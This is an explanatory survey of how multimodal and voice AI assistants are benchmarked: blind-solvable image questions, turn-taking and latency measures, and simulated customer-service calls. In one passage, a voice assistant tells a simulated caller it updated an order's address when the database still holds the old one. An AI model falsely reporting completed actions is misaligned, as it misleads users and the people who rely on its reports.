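The obvious fix is to remove the items that models can answer without the picture. Yuan and colleagues dropped every item that their five models answered correctly more than half the time without it, or more than 80% of the time for yes-or-no questions. This removed 40.7% of the pool. They then dropped faulty items and those that nearly every model solved with the picture, which left only 15.7% of MMMU. The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points. Removing blind-solvable items explains only part of that fall, since removing items that nearly every model solved also lowers scores. The ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.98 between the old and new orders. So the original benchmarks were good enough for telling strong models from weak ones, even though their scores overstated what the models could do with images.

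Rankings of closely matched models are less reliable. Asadi and colleagues deleted every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without seeing the image, which removed about three quarters of each of three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, GPT-5.1 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 76.0% to 68.0% before the deletions and trailed it by 67.1% to 68.2% afterwards. Only 428 questions were left, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's new lead amounts to about five questions and means little, but the loss of GPT-5.1's eight-point lead is more interesting.

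Deleting questions this way also removes good ones that a model happened to guess correctly, and it biases the set that remains. On MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. The cleaning kept only questions that the model had answered incorrectly without the image, so the model was wrong again whenever seeing the image didn't change its answer. Asadi and colleagues therefore warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures.

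Removing questions that text-only models can solve also becomes less effective as newer models appear. MMMU-Pro was filtered this way, yet these three newer models each answered between 45% and 50% of its questions correctly without the images.

The best evidence that removing such questions can work comes from VSI-Bench, because Brown and colleagues compared their cleaned version with random deletion. They wrote filters by hand for each type of question and removed 54% of the items. For the LLaVA-Video model that had trained on similar questions, the blind score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 and the score with video fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The video's contribution, which is the difference between the two scores, therefore rose from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas deleting the same number of items at random left it at 12.4. The contribution barely changed for models whose blind scores were already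 low. The filters also changed the mix of questions, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones, so the researchers released the filtered version as a separate test.

Rewriting questions lets a benchmark keep its images. One simple method is to delete the answer options and let the model reply in its own words. On AI2D, this cut the average score of DatologyAI's 27 models from 77.56% to 40.53%. Scores fell partly because models could no longer make lucky guesses or use hints in the options, and partly because the task was harder.

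Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new questions for 540 images. For the hardest version, Gemini was given the image but not the original question. Without the images, six open models answered 1–9% of the new questions correctly, and adding the images raised their accuracy by 16 to 45 points. However, the same models had answered only 5–9% of the original questions correctly without the images, so the new questions had little blind-solving to reduce. The method also took a lot of human work, because reviewers had to correct 42.8% of the answers to the hardest version.

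A third option is to leave the benchmark unchanged and publish the blind score beside the usual one. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* does this for GPT-6 Astra, with three attempts per task. Without the images, the model passed 67 of 522 tasks at least once but only 4 on all three attempts. The repeated attempts separate lucky guesses from questions that a model can reliably solve blind.

Blind scores depend on how the tester removes the image. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that seven models fell to near chance on three benchmarks when they received no image, but that most stayed well above chance with a plain black one, which holds no more information about the scene. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse when they told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Blind scores also depend on how the tester counts refusals. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), where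 refusals counted as wrong answers, 28 models averaged 35.5% with images and 21.0% without. Only 9.2% of the blind replies pointed out that an image was missing. Under that rule, a model that sensibly asks for the image gets a low blind score, which makes images seem to contribute more to its full score, so comparisons between models that refuse and models that guess can mislead. A blind score is much more useful if the tester also publishes the refusal rate, the guessing rate and exactly how the image was removed.

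### Blind-solvable questions and models that ignore images

Even when a question can be answered without its image, a model may still use the image when it has one. Similarly, a pupil who knows that mosquitoes develop in four stages may still count the stages in the diagram. Asadi and colleagues raise the same caveat about their own results.

Researchers had this argument earlier about tests that ask whether one sentence follows from another. Models could often answer after reading only one sentence, which suggested that models given both might be ignoring the other. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tested this by editing the other sentence to change the correct answer. Models given both sentences did use the edited one, even when the unedited sentence strongly suggested the original answer.

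The equivalent for images is to change the picture and keep the question. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked eight systems yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. A text-only medical model scored 55.3%, higher than two of the models that received the X-rays. The researchers then swapped in another patient's X-ray. Four systems changed about half of their correct answers when the new X-ray called for the opposite answer, but only 18–26% when it called for the same answer. They were clearly using the images, though not reliably. Another model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" to every question, which would earn a perfect score on a test where the finding was always present.

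Some models do ignore the image when they answer. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used pairs of pictures, such as an ordinary ostrich and one edited to have three legs. A small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, counted correctly in 138 of the ordinary pictures and gave the same answer for the edited versions of 131 of them. In about half of the cases where the model gave the familiar number for an edited picture, a separate small network could read the right number from the model's internal activity, so the information was present but did not determine the answer.

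A low blind score doesn't rule out shortcuts. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) hides each answer in a pair of code words, one in each of two sentences. A model given one sentence can only guess, but a model given both gets a perfect score without understanding either. A picture test could contain a similar shortcut that the blind test would miss, such as a background that gives the answer away once the model knows the question.

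### What still images leave out

Even when every item in a picture test is sound, the model receives the question together with a picture that somebody chose because it contains the answer, and it has as long as it needs with both. A live assistant gets whatever the phone happens to be pointed at, and the question may come after the relevant thing has left the frame.

Viewing time and question order can change how accurately people answer questions about images. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 153 people answer 960 questions from ten picture benchmarks. Some saw the image for 80 milliseconds and others for as long as they liked, and the question came either before or after it. Accuracy ranged from 66.9% for people who glimpsed the image before reading the question to 81.0% for those who read the question first and had unlimited time. On one benchmark the difference was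 24 points. Of 20 models, 13 beat the people who had only a glimpse, but only six beat those who had the question first and unlimited time. The effect may differ in size for a live assistant. But because the pictures and questions were the same throughout, the results suggest that a single accuracy figure for a picture test leaves out conditions that change constantly in a live conversation.

Questions about recorded video involve movement and the order of events, but the recording is complete before the model answers. In Asadi and colleagues' tests on Video-MME, each model received up to 50 frames sampled from a clip. An assistant asked to say when the milk starts to boil should answer at that moment, using the frames it has received so far. A model that receives the whole clip can see the milk boil over and work backwards. It also can't speak too early or interrupt, and its score doesn't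 measure whether it would ignore the camera during a live conversation.

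## Timed tests of pauses, interruptions and replies

To find out whether an assistant speaks too early, a tester has to play it sound at normal speed and record when it answers. In a timed test, a program streams a recording of a user to the assistant and records the assistant's output on a second track that starts at the same moment. A speech recogniser then finds the start and end of every word on both tracks, and fixed rules turn those times into results. For example, if the user's last word ends at 6.0 seconds and the assistant's first word starts at 6.8, the response latency is 0.8 seconds.

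Timed tests have found large differences in timing between assistants that answer questions about equally well. But the scores depend on where the tester takes the measurements and what the tester considers good timing.

### Full-Duplex-Bench

OpenAI and several research groups use a test that Lin, Lian and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Full-Duplex-Bench*. Its main measure is the takeover rate, the share of test items in which the system starts a turn of its own. Silence doesn't count as a turn, and neither does a backchannel, which the researchers define as a single word lasting less than a second. The test covers four behaviours:

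- Pause handling (353 items). The user stops in the middle of a turn and then goes on. In the items from real conversations, the pause lasts 0.4 to 1.0 seconds. The assistant should keep quiet, so a low takeover rate is good.
- Turn-taking (119 items). The user finishes, and the assistant should answer. A high takeover rate is good, and so is a short response latency.
- Backchannelling (55 items). The user talks at length. A low takeover rate is good, and the test also compares the timing of the assistant's "mhm"s with the moments at which human listeners chose to respond.
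- Interruption (200 items). A synthetic user cuts in with something new. A high takeover rate is good, and GPT-4o grades the reply from 0 to 5.

Takeover rates after finished turns and in pauses should be read together, because an assistant that talked at every opportunity would score 100% on both, which is perfect after a finished turn but the worst possible result in a pause. In the first results, on recordings of real conversations, Moshi took over after 94% of finished turns and in 98% of pauses. Freeze-Omni, an open model with a separate component for deciding when to speak, took over after 34% of finished turns and in 48% of pauses. Both spoke more often when they should have waited than when they should have answered. A 2025 version of Gemini Live did better, taking over after 66% of finished turns and in 31% of pauses.

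Moshi looks better than Gemini Live on response latency alone, averaging 0.27 seconds against 1.30. The average latency also covers only the turns a system answers, so Freeze-Omni's 0.95 seconds leaves out the two thirds of turns it missed. The one-word rule can also mislead. If a user asks for the capital of France and the assistant promptly says "Paris", the rule counts the answer as a backchannel.

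*Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) added overlapping speech. While the assistant is answering, the user interrupts, says something like "uh-huh" or speaks to another person, or a stranger talks in the background. GPT-4o labels what the assistant does next, such as responding to the new speech or resuming its answer. The table gives the share of items in which each system responded to the new speech. A high figure is good in the first column and bad in the others.

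| System | Interruption | "Uh-huh" | User speaks to someone else | Background voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 78% | 3% | 91% | 93% |
| Freeze-Omni | 72% | 7% | 58% | 63% |
| Moshi | 50% | 2% | 20% | 21% |
| Gemini Live | 33% | 1% | 0% | 70% |
| Amazon Nova Sonic | 24% | 0% | 10% | 1% |

GPT-4o Realtime handled interruptions best, but it also replied to almost all speech from other people in the room. Nova Sonic ignored both background voices and most interruptions. Version 1.5 also measures how quickly a system stops talking. GPT-4o Realtime stopped within about 0.2 seconds on average in all four situations, including after "uh-huh", so its quick stops don't show that it recognised an interruption.

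These are older models, but newer ones can still mistake background speech for speech addressed to them. Agora, which sells real-time audio technology, tested ChatGPT's voice modes in July 2026 in a noisy room where nobody was addressing them. GPT-Live answered background voices in 4 of 30 ten-second windows, while the older modes stayed silent. Later versions of the benchmark, including *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026), test longer conversations and tool use.

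### When people start to speak

To judge whether an assistant starts speaking too early, a tester needs to know when people start. For *TurnBench*, Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues (2026) recorded 30 hours of conversation between pairs of voice actors and had three annotators label every change of speaker. The next speaker began a median of 151 milliseconds before the current one had finished, excluding interruptions, or 281 milliseconds including them.

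People can reply this quickly because they predict the end of a turn. Eskimez, Kumar and colleagues note in *TurnBench*, a company article about the same benchmark, that planning a single word takes about 600 milliseconds, so someone who waited for silence would always be late. The 151-millisecond figure is not a universal norm, though. The recordings include arguments and joint problem-solving, and 64% of speaker changes involved overlap, compared with 43% in an older collection of telephone calls. The average gap also differs by language, and is about 7 milliseconds in Japanese and 470 in Danish.

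Jiang and colleagues tested 14 systems, most of them detectors that decide when a turn has ended. A detection counts if it falls between 0.25 seconds before the true end and 3 seconds after it. A simple loudness detector was the only one as quick as people, with its median detection 117 milliseconds before the end, but it mistook 63% of mid-turn pauses for endings. The best system overall, Voice Activity Projection, predicts who will speak next. It found 84.5% of endings with 5.5% false alarms, and its median detection came 368 milliseconds after the end. Gemini 3.1 Live found 65.7% of endings with 2.2% false alarms, but its replies began 1.23 seconds after the end, a delay that includes network time and speech generation.

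### InteractionBench (voice)

*InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured timing and content on the same systems. It is best labelled InteractionBench (voice), because a benchmark for video assistants has the same name. The researchers, from the company AveraLabs, designed 221 items and ran them on seven systems. Three are commercial services: GPT-Live (with GPT-5.5 as its second model), GPT-Realtime-2.1 and Gemini 3.1 Live. Three are open models: Moshi, Freeze-Omni and NVIDIA's PersonaPlex. The seventh is a cascade the researchers assembled themselves. A few runs are missing, which leaves 1,519 graded runs.

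Five scenarios make up the timing score, and each has its own rule for a pass:

- Backchannel (20 items): while the user tells a long story, the system gives at least one short acknowledgement and says nothing longer than 3 seconds or 10 words.
- Pause (30): the user's sentence has 1.5 seconds of silence in the middle. No word from the system may begin in that gap, not even "mhm", and the system must speak afterwards.
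- Turn-taking (30): the reply starts between 50 milliseconds before and 2.5 seconds after the end of the user's last word.
- User backchannel (30): the user says "ok" or "mhm" during the system's answer, and the answer continues.
- Interruption (30): the user cuts in with an unrelated request, and the next thing the system says addresses it.

| System | Backchannel | Pause | Turn-taking | User backchannel | Interruption | All timing items |
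|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live | 60% | 77% | 97% | 97% | 93% | 86% |
| Gemini Live | 50% | 46% | 96% | 83% | 100% | 77% |
| GPT-Realtime | 10% | 87% | 93% | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| PersonaPlex | 83% | 75% | 18% | 77% | 93% | 68% |
| Freeze-Omni | 0% | 50% | 97% | 40% | 73% | 57% |
| Cascade | 5% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 23% | 49% |
| Moshi | 78% | 29% | 4% | 70% | 36% | 41% |

The cascade's scores show why the individual scenarios are more informative than the total. The cascade answered every finished turn on time, but it also started replying at every pause, because its detector ends the turn after half a second of silence. It passed every user-backchannel item only because it doesn't listen while it speaks, which is also why it handled interruptions badly.

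The cascade nevertheless passed the most spoken tasks, 38 of 50. The tasks include logic puzzles, counting down, and staying quiet while the user thinks aloud. The three commercial systems passed 34 to 36 and the open models 3 to 9. Among the six systems that He and colleagues classify as full-duplex, those with better timing also tended to answer better (rank correlation 0.83). Adding the cascade, whose timing was among the worst despite its top score, cut the correlation to 0.36.

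Every system failed one kind of spoken task, in which the user asks for an immediate correction of any grammatical mistake and then says something like "Yesterday I go to the market." The correction has to start 50 to 300 milliseconds after the wrong word, while the user is still talking. No system would have passed even if the limit had been one second.

The remaining items cover whispering, volume and memory. Gemini Live whispered on request in 8 of 10 items, GPT-Live and GPT-Realtime in 2 each, and the others in none. Across all systems, only 2 of 35 whispered requests got a quieter reply. In ten conversations of more than 20 turns, the commercial systems gave answers consistent with earlier turns in 67% to 88% of checks, and the open models in 14% to 35%. Some of the failed checks were missing replies, including 10 of GPT-Realtime's 17.

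### One set of replies on two clocks

GPT-Live's 86% was measured at the client, the program at the user's end of the connection. He and colleagues reached all three commercial systems over the internet through a proxy, while the open models ran locally. Of the three, only GPT-Live's server also reports when its speech started. The speech reached the client a median of 1.47 seconds after that time. The researchers then scored the same runs again using the server's times.

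| Scenario | Passes at the client | Passes on the server's clock |
|---|---|---|
| Backchannel | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Pause | 23 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Turn-taking | 29 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| User backchannel | 29 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Interruption | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| All timing items | 121 of 140 (86%) | 78 of 140 (56%) |

Let $t$ be the moment when the model starts its reply, counted in seconds from the end of the user's last word, and let $\delta$ be the delay on the way to the user. The user hears the reply at $t + \delta$, so it passes the turn-taking rule if

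$$-0.05 \le t + \delta \le 2.5.$$

Suppose the model starts 0.3 seconds before the user finishes, so that $t = -0.3$. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, the user hears the reply 1.2 seconds after finishing, and the item passes. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the reply arrives 0.1 seconds before the user finishes, and the same behaviour fails. A model that starts at $t = 1.2$ fails with the 1.5-second delay, because its reply arrives after 2.7 seconds, but passes with the 0.2-second delay.

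This is close to what GPT-Live did. On the server's clock, it started 0.1 to 0.5 seconds early in 21 of the 30 turn-taking items. In the pause items, it spoke during 28 of the 30 gaps, but most of that speech arrived too late to count as a failure. The pause rule passes a reply that the model starts 0.5 seconds into the gap if it arrives 1.5 seconds later, when the user is talking again.

Slowness could have helped GPT-Realtime in the same way. Its developer settings in this test ended a turn after half a second of silence, yet it passed 87% of the 1.5-second pauses. Its median reply to a finished question took 1.46 seconds to reach the client, so it may often have treated the pause as the end of the turn but made no sound before the user resumed. He and colleagues can't check this because neither GPT-Realtime nor Gemini Live reports server times.

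Both of GPT-Live's scores are accurate, but the 86% reflects what a user behind that particular proxy would have heard, while the 56% describes the model with no delay, which no real user experiences. Someone with a good connection would probably get a result in between. Starting slightly early may even be sensible, since a reply that starts 0.3 seconds early would sound almost perfectly timed over a connection with a 0.35-second delay, but speaking in nearly every pause is harder to defend.

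GPT-Live's audio arrives without timestamps or silences, so the researchers had to rebuild the client's timeline from logs and transcripts. They checked the method on three extra recordings, and the remaining uncertainty could move the client's pause score only between 21 and 23. The server's clock drifted by about 6% on long conversations, so they used it only for the short timing items.

OpenAI's evaluation guide for developers also places GPT-Live's speech on the client's timeline. For live conversations, its software adds a playback reserve of 400 milliseconds, and the guide warns that the resulting latency is "not a model-only measurement". The difference between model and system latency can be large even without a slow proxy. *HiThink Turn* (2026), which describes a component that controls when a cascade speaks, reports latencies of 0.16 seconds for the model and 0.63 seconds for the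 whole system on Full-Duplex-Bench. Uberti and Malkani write that OpenAI's engineers found metrics that mixed up different sources of latency while testing GPT-Live.

### OpenAI's 30-point gain

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full-Duplex-Bench, with large gains in latency and interactive behaviour. InteractionBench (voice) also found GPT-Live ahead, at least when measured at the client, by 86% to 70%. GPT-Live led because it gave backchannels and kept talking when the user said "ok" or "mhm", but GPT-Realtime-2.1 handled pauses better.

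The delay has been removed from only one of the two scores, GPT-Live's 56% and GPT-Realtime's 70%, so comparing them can't show that OpenAI's newer model is worse. But the example shows how much a gain in points can depend on the connection. To interpret the 30 points, a reader needs to know where OpenAI timed the replies, how long the delay was for each model, and how OpenAI combined the results, since Lin and colleagues reported the four behaviours separately.

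The older model's settings also matter. OpenAI's developer service offers two turn detectors for GPT-Realtime, one that relies on silence alone and another that also checks whether the words sound finished. Jiang and colleagues found that the silence-only detector caught 95.5% of turn endings but also fired in 52.5% of mid-turn pauses, while the detector that also checks the words caught 30.3% of endings and fired in 1.8% of pauses. Changing this one setting could therefore considerably shrink or widen a new model's lead over GPT-Realtime.

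The best reason to think that users notice an improvement comes from outside these tests. OpenAI says that Speak, which makes a language-tutoring app, found that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less than earlier turn-based systems did. This is an early figure from a customer, published in OpenAI's own announcement, but it describes behaviour that learners would hear.

### Fast replies against patience

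A system that waits longer before speaking has more evidence about whether the user has finished, but it replies later. In *D2*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off by converting Qwen3-Omni, a turn-based voice model, into several full-duplex versions that take in sound in pieces of different lengths. With 80-millisecond pieces, the model answered after 0.52 seconds on average but stayed quiet in only 21.3% of Full-Duplex-Bench's synthetic pauses. With pieces of just over a second, it took 1.38 seconds on average and stayed quiet in 61.6%.

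So a developer can reduce an assistant's latency by making it more likely to speak during pauses, or make it interrupt fewer pauses by increasing its latency, without improving its judgement. The trade-off varies between models. When Chang and colleagues converted another model, LLaMA-Omni 2, the fastest version answered after 0.75 seconds and kept quiet in 74.5% of pauses, while the slowest answered after 1.45 seconds and kept quiet in 70.8%. Improving both measures at once, on the same equipment, is much better evidence of progress than improving only one.

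Detecting interruptions involves a similar trade-off, between reacting quickly and avoiding false alarms, because "right" sounds the same at first whether it is a backchannel (a sign of attention) or the start of an objection ("right, but..."). In TurnBench, OpenAI's silence detector reacted to interruptions after a median of 184 milliseconds, but it also reacted to 46% of backchannels and noises. Voice Activity Projection waited about a second and reduced those false alarms to 11%, while still catching 94.5% of interruptions. Every system had more false alarms in casual conversation than in arguments, because people say "mhm" a lot when they chat. A test that used only arguments would understate how often false alarms occur in casual conversation.

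A score can also change when the model's predictions stay the same. *HiThink Turn* compares two rules for starting a reply on the interruption items of version 1.5. Under the narrower rule, the controller started a reply only when the model predicted that a response was due. Under the wider rule, it also started one when the model predicted an interruption. With the same predictions, the wider rule raised success from 89% to 98% and cut the average time to a decision from 3.38 to 1.32 seconds.

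### Pass rules as choices

A reply that starts 200 milliseconds before the user finishes would fail on InteractionBench (voice), which allows a start at most 50 milliseconds early, but pass on TurnBench, where the limit is 250 milliseconds. Full-Duplex-Bench would record it as having no latency, since the official metric sets the latency of any early start to zero, according to *Decoupling Turn-Taking from Semantics* (2026). *M3-DuplexBench* (2026) adds a measure of how far each reply is from human timing, so a reply can be penalized as much for being too early as for being too late.

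The right rule depends on the task. A strict limit suits an assistant that takes down a phone number, where talking over the last digit does harm, while a looser one suits a chat. But more than half of the ordinary speaker changes in TurnBench's human conversations would fail the 50-millisecond limit.

He and colleagues acknowledge this and call their time windows "normative choices". They rescored the results under other limits and found that little changed. Allowing replies to start up to 300 milliseconds early changed only Moshi's turn-taking result, from 1 pass to 3 out of 28. Allowing short backchannels in pauses gave PersonaPlex four more passes and GPT-Live and Moshi two more each. With replies up to 150 milliseconds early and backchannels both allowed, no system's timing score rose by more than 3 points. They also advise readers to rely more on the results for separate scenarios than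 on the total, and they have released the recordings so that others can apply different rules.

The check is convincing for scores measured at the client, but there network delay had already pushed GPT-Live's replies well past the limit. The limit matters a great deal on the server's clock, where allowing replies to start half a second early would pass all 21 early replies and raise GPT-Live's timing score from 56% to about 71%.

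Researchers sometimes change a rule in response to the systems' results. He et al. originally required a response within 300 milliseconds of a keyword in a spoken list, and every system scored zero because even correct responses came seconds later. They dropped the limit for all systems, and the commercial ones then passed 8 to 10 of the 10 items. In the interruption items, the test software ignored very short replies, so five correct answers from GPT-Live, such as "Twelve", were marked as failures until the researchers corrected the results by hand.

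Lin and colleagues defend their benchmark differently, describing its metrics as "descriptive rather than prescriptive", meaning that developers should decide which behaviours matter for their product. For instance, they suggest that a car assistant should yield quickly when the driver speaks, while a smart speaker in a shared room should keep talking through background conversation. They also say that their original benchmark doesn't connect its measures to what people prefer. This is a reasonable defence of reporting the measurements separately, but it doesn't support adding them into a single score.

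### Small samples, synthetic voices and unequal instructions

InteractionBench (voice) has 10 to 30 items per scenario, so a single item is worth 3 to 10 percentage points. On the spoken tasks, the cascade passed 38 out of 50 (95% confidence interval 63% to 86%) and GPT-Live passed 34 (54% to 79%). The intervals overlap so much that He and colleagues don't rank the top four systems. This kind of chance variation can't explain GPT-Live's fall from 86% to 56%, because both figures come from the same runs.

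InteractionBench (voice) always uses a synthetic voice for the user, with no background noise, and the pause is pure silence in the middle of a sentence. Full-Duplex-Bench has both synthetic and real pauses, which gives some idea of how much this matters. Freeze-Omni took over in 64% of the synthetic pauses and 48% of the real ones, while Gemini Live did so in 26% and 31%. Because Freeze-Omni took over less often in real pauses and Gemini Live more often, a tester can't correct synthetic results by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

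The systems in InteractionBench (voice) also received different instructions. The three commercial ones were told to jump in with corrections if the user asked for help with grammar, and this instruction was included even in scenarios unrelated to grammar. Moshi got no instructions because it doesn't accept written ones. Some of what GPT-Live said during pauses was unrequested grammar advice, such as "You don't need a comma." The instruction may have caused some of its 28 failures on the server's clock, but the researchers haven't run the test without it.

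The interruptions also came at different points in the systems' answers. The user typically cut in less than a second after GPT-Realtime, Gemini Live and Freeze-Omni started to answer, but 1.6 to 2.9 seconds after the others did. He and colleagues report all of this and warn against comparing the interruption results directly. Where the timing varied within a system, it did not affect whether the system passed, which suggests that the effect is small.

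Using a recorded user is a further limitation. To keep longer natural conversations coherent, *MTR-DuplexBench* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) puts the original human replies into the history before each new turn, which has the same drawback as the fixed histories in Audio MultiChallenge. A recorded user also can't react to bad timing. If an assistant cuts in after "So I was thinking about...", the recording still continues with "maybe repainting the living room".

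## Tests with simulated callers

A simulated caller is a program that plays the user in a live spoken test. Unlike a recording, it chooses each line in response to the assistant. Researchers mostly use simulated callers to test customer service, where they can easily measure success by checking whether the company's database ends up with the right order.

The most detailed results come from a test that Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) introduced in *τ-Voice*. Most of these researchers work at Sierra, which sells AI customer-service agents.

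### A call about a jigsaw puzzle

τ-Voice reuses 278 tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a simulated customer types to a text assistant. There are 114 tasks for a shop, 114 for a phone company and 50 for an airline. The assistant receives a policy document and tools for reading and changing a database.

In one shop task, a customer called Mei Patel has ordered a 1,000-piece jigsaw that is too hard for her child and wants the easiest one instead. She may also have mistyped her address. GPT-4.1, a text model from OpenAI, plays Patel, with instructions on what she wants, what she knows (her name and address) and what she has forgotten (her email address). A speech synthesiser reads her lines aloud in a Sichuan accent. Software then adds street noise and an occasional car horn, cough or remark to someone else, such as "Give me a moment." It also reduces the sound to telephone quality and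 deletes short stretches of it, as a poor connection would.

The caller and the assistant exchange sound in steps of 200 milliseconds, and both can talk during the same step. The caller waits for one second of silence before answering. While the assistant is talking, GPT-4.1 decides every two seconds whether the caller should interrupt or say "mm-hmm". The voice services keep time by the amount of audio they receive, so the simulation can pause while GPT-4.1 writes a line. The designers could therefore use a capable model as the caller, even one too slow for live speech.

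When the call ends, a program compares the database with the state it should be in. A language model also checks whether the assistant told the caller everything the task required. The main score is pass@1, the share of tasks completed on a single attempt.

Patel's call to Gemini Live lasted three minutes and required four changes: a new address on each of two orders, a new address in her profile, and a different puzzle. Gemini Live talked over her opening request, searched for an email address she had never given, and eventually found her account by name and postcode. It updated her profile but never exchanged the puzzle. It also told her that it had updated the address on one of the orders. Patel thanked it and hung up. Anyone reading only the transcript would have thought that order had the new address, but the database still held the old one.

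### The text-to-voice gap in March 2026

Ray and colleagues tested voice models from three companies. In "clean" calls, the caller had an American accent, never interrupted and called from a silent room. "Realistic" calls added other accents, noise, a poor connection, interruptions, "mm-hmm"s and speech meant for someone else. The table gives pass@1 in March 2026, averaged over the three industries.

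| System | Text | Voice, clean | Voice, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasons before answering) | 85% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 (does not) | 54% | – | – |
| xAI's Grok voice agent | – | 51% | 38% |
| OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 | – | 49% | 35% |
| Google's Gemini Live 2.5 | – | 31% | 26% |

The gap between 85% and 38% looks like the cost of speaking instead of typing, but that is only part of it. Let $T_r$ be the score of the text model that reasons, $T_n$ the score of the one that doesn't, and $V_c$ and $V_r$ a voice model's scores on clean and realistic calls. Then

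$$T_r - V_r = (T_r - T_n) + (T_n - V_c) + (V_c - V_r).$$

For xAI's model, the gap is about 46 points. Roughly 31 of these, or two thirds, are the difference between two text models, 3 come from moving from text to clean speech, and 12 remain. For Google's model, the 59 points split into 31, 23 and 5 in the same order, so it lost far more points than xAI's model in moving from text to clean speech.

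This split is rough, because GPT-4.1 only approximates a voice model with the speech removed. It also varies by industry. On the phone-company tasks, GPT-5 scored 90% and GPT-4.1 scored 34%, both working from text, while xAI's voice model scored 58% on clean calls. A plain-language summary published with the conference version of *τ-Voice* attributes the gap largely to voice itself, which fits Google's results better than xAI's.

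To find out which complications do the damage, the researchers added them to clean calls one at a time, using only the shop tasks.

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% | 55% |
| Noise and poor connection | 40% | 67% | 46% | 51% |
| Accents | 44% | 60% | 30% | 44% |
| Turn-taking | 33% | 57% | 52% | 47% |
| Everything | 30% | 45% | 39% | 38% |

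Accents lowered scores the most on average, but the drop was 18 points for xAI's model and only one for Google's. Turn-taking, which covers interruptions, "mm-hmm"s, coughs and remarks to other people, lowered the score of Google's model more than any other condition did. OpenAI's model scored highest under both conditions. Google's model scored higher than xAI's with accents but lower with turn-taking.

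The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. The researchers ran the shop tasks twice, and OpenAI's model scored 71% on clean calls in one run and averaged 67.5% over both, which puts the other run at about 64%. That seven-point difference between identical tests is larger than any of the losses from noise or the four points that xAI's model apparently gained from turn-taking. But the drop from clean to realistic calls was statistically significant for all three models.

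Ray and colleagues also measured how the models behaved during realistic calls. OpenAI's model interrupted the caller 14 times per 100 turns, Google's 21 times and xAI's 84 times. One sentence in the paper says that Google's model interrupted least, but both results tables show the lowest rate for OpenAI's. OpenAI's model always stopped when the caller interrupted, but it correctly ignored only 2% of "mm-hmm"s and 10% of remarks to other people. xAI's model ignored 93% of the "mm-hmm"s. OpenAI's model had the lowest average latency, 0.90 seconds, but that figure combines the time to start a reply with the time to stop talking. xAI's model started replying sooner, after 1.15 seconds compared with 1.39 for OpenAI's.

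### Why the calls failed

Two reviewers examined 91 failed calls and identified the first serious mistake in each. They agreed on 76 calls and settled the other 15 by discussion. Forty-three of the calls involved tasks that two text models had completed but most voice models failed even on clean calls. The other 48 involved tasks that most voice models completed on clean calls but failed on realistic ones, so the 91 calls were not a random sample.

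The assistant made the first serious mistake in 34 of the 43 clean calls and 43 of the 48 realistic ones. Across both groups, 29 of these mistakes were errors of logic or procedure, such as changing the wrong item or losing track of a request. Another 26 were mishearings, 12 were cases where the assistant made something up, and 10 were timeouts or failures to respond. On clean calls, 13 of the 34 mistakes were errors of logic or procedure and 10 were mishearings, so perfect hearing would not have prevented most of them.

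Identity checks caused the most trouble. If the assistant gets one letter of a name or email address wrong, it can't find the account, so it can't do anything the customer wants. The models made such errors even when the caller spelled the name out.

Ordinary tests of speech recognition can overlook errors in exact values, such as phone numbers and file paths, because they count every word equally. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) compares two recognisers on 300 recordings of workplace speech. Both had error rates near 10%, but one preserved 87.31% of exact values and the other 78.81%. Either could produce a readable transcript, but the difference would matter a great deal to a company choosing one for identity checks.

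### From 30% to 67% in eight months

According to Sierra's article *𝜏-voice*, the best voice score on the benchmark rose from 30% (OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, August 2025) to 67% (xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, April 2026). Of that 37-point gain, 29 points came in the last two months. Sierra attributes that jump to reasoning, which the new Grok model does and its predecessor did not. By then, the best voice model had passed GPT-4.1's 54% and reached 79% of the best text models' score.

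Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, found a smaller gain when it ran the 278 tasks itself. It gave the same Grok model 52.1%, according to BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads*. Its score for the August 2025 model was 30.4%, almost the same as Sierra's, so the best score rose by about 22 points, compared with 37 in Sierra's tests. Sierra keeps its official caller voices private, and Artificial Analysis adapted the public ones. The different voices may explain part of the discrepancy. Voice models clearly improved a lot in eight months, but a 15-point difference between two runs of one benchmark is a good reason to compare only scores from the same tester.

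Scores have continued to rise. The table shows a selection from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* in early December 2026. The conversation score comes from a subset of Full-Duplex-Bench.

| System | Spoken reasoning puzzles | Conversation | Customer-service tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Realtime (August 2025) | 83.3% | 93.9% | 30.4% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1, high | 95.8% | 95.7% | 45.7% |
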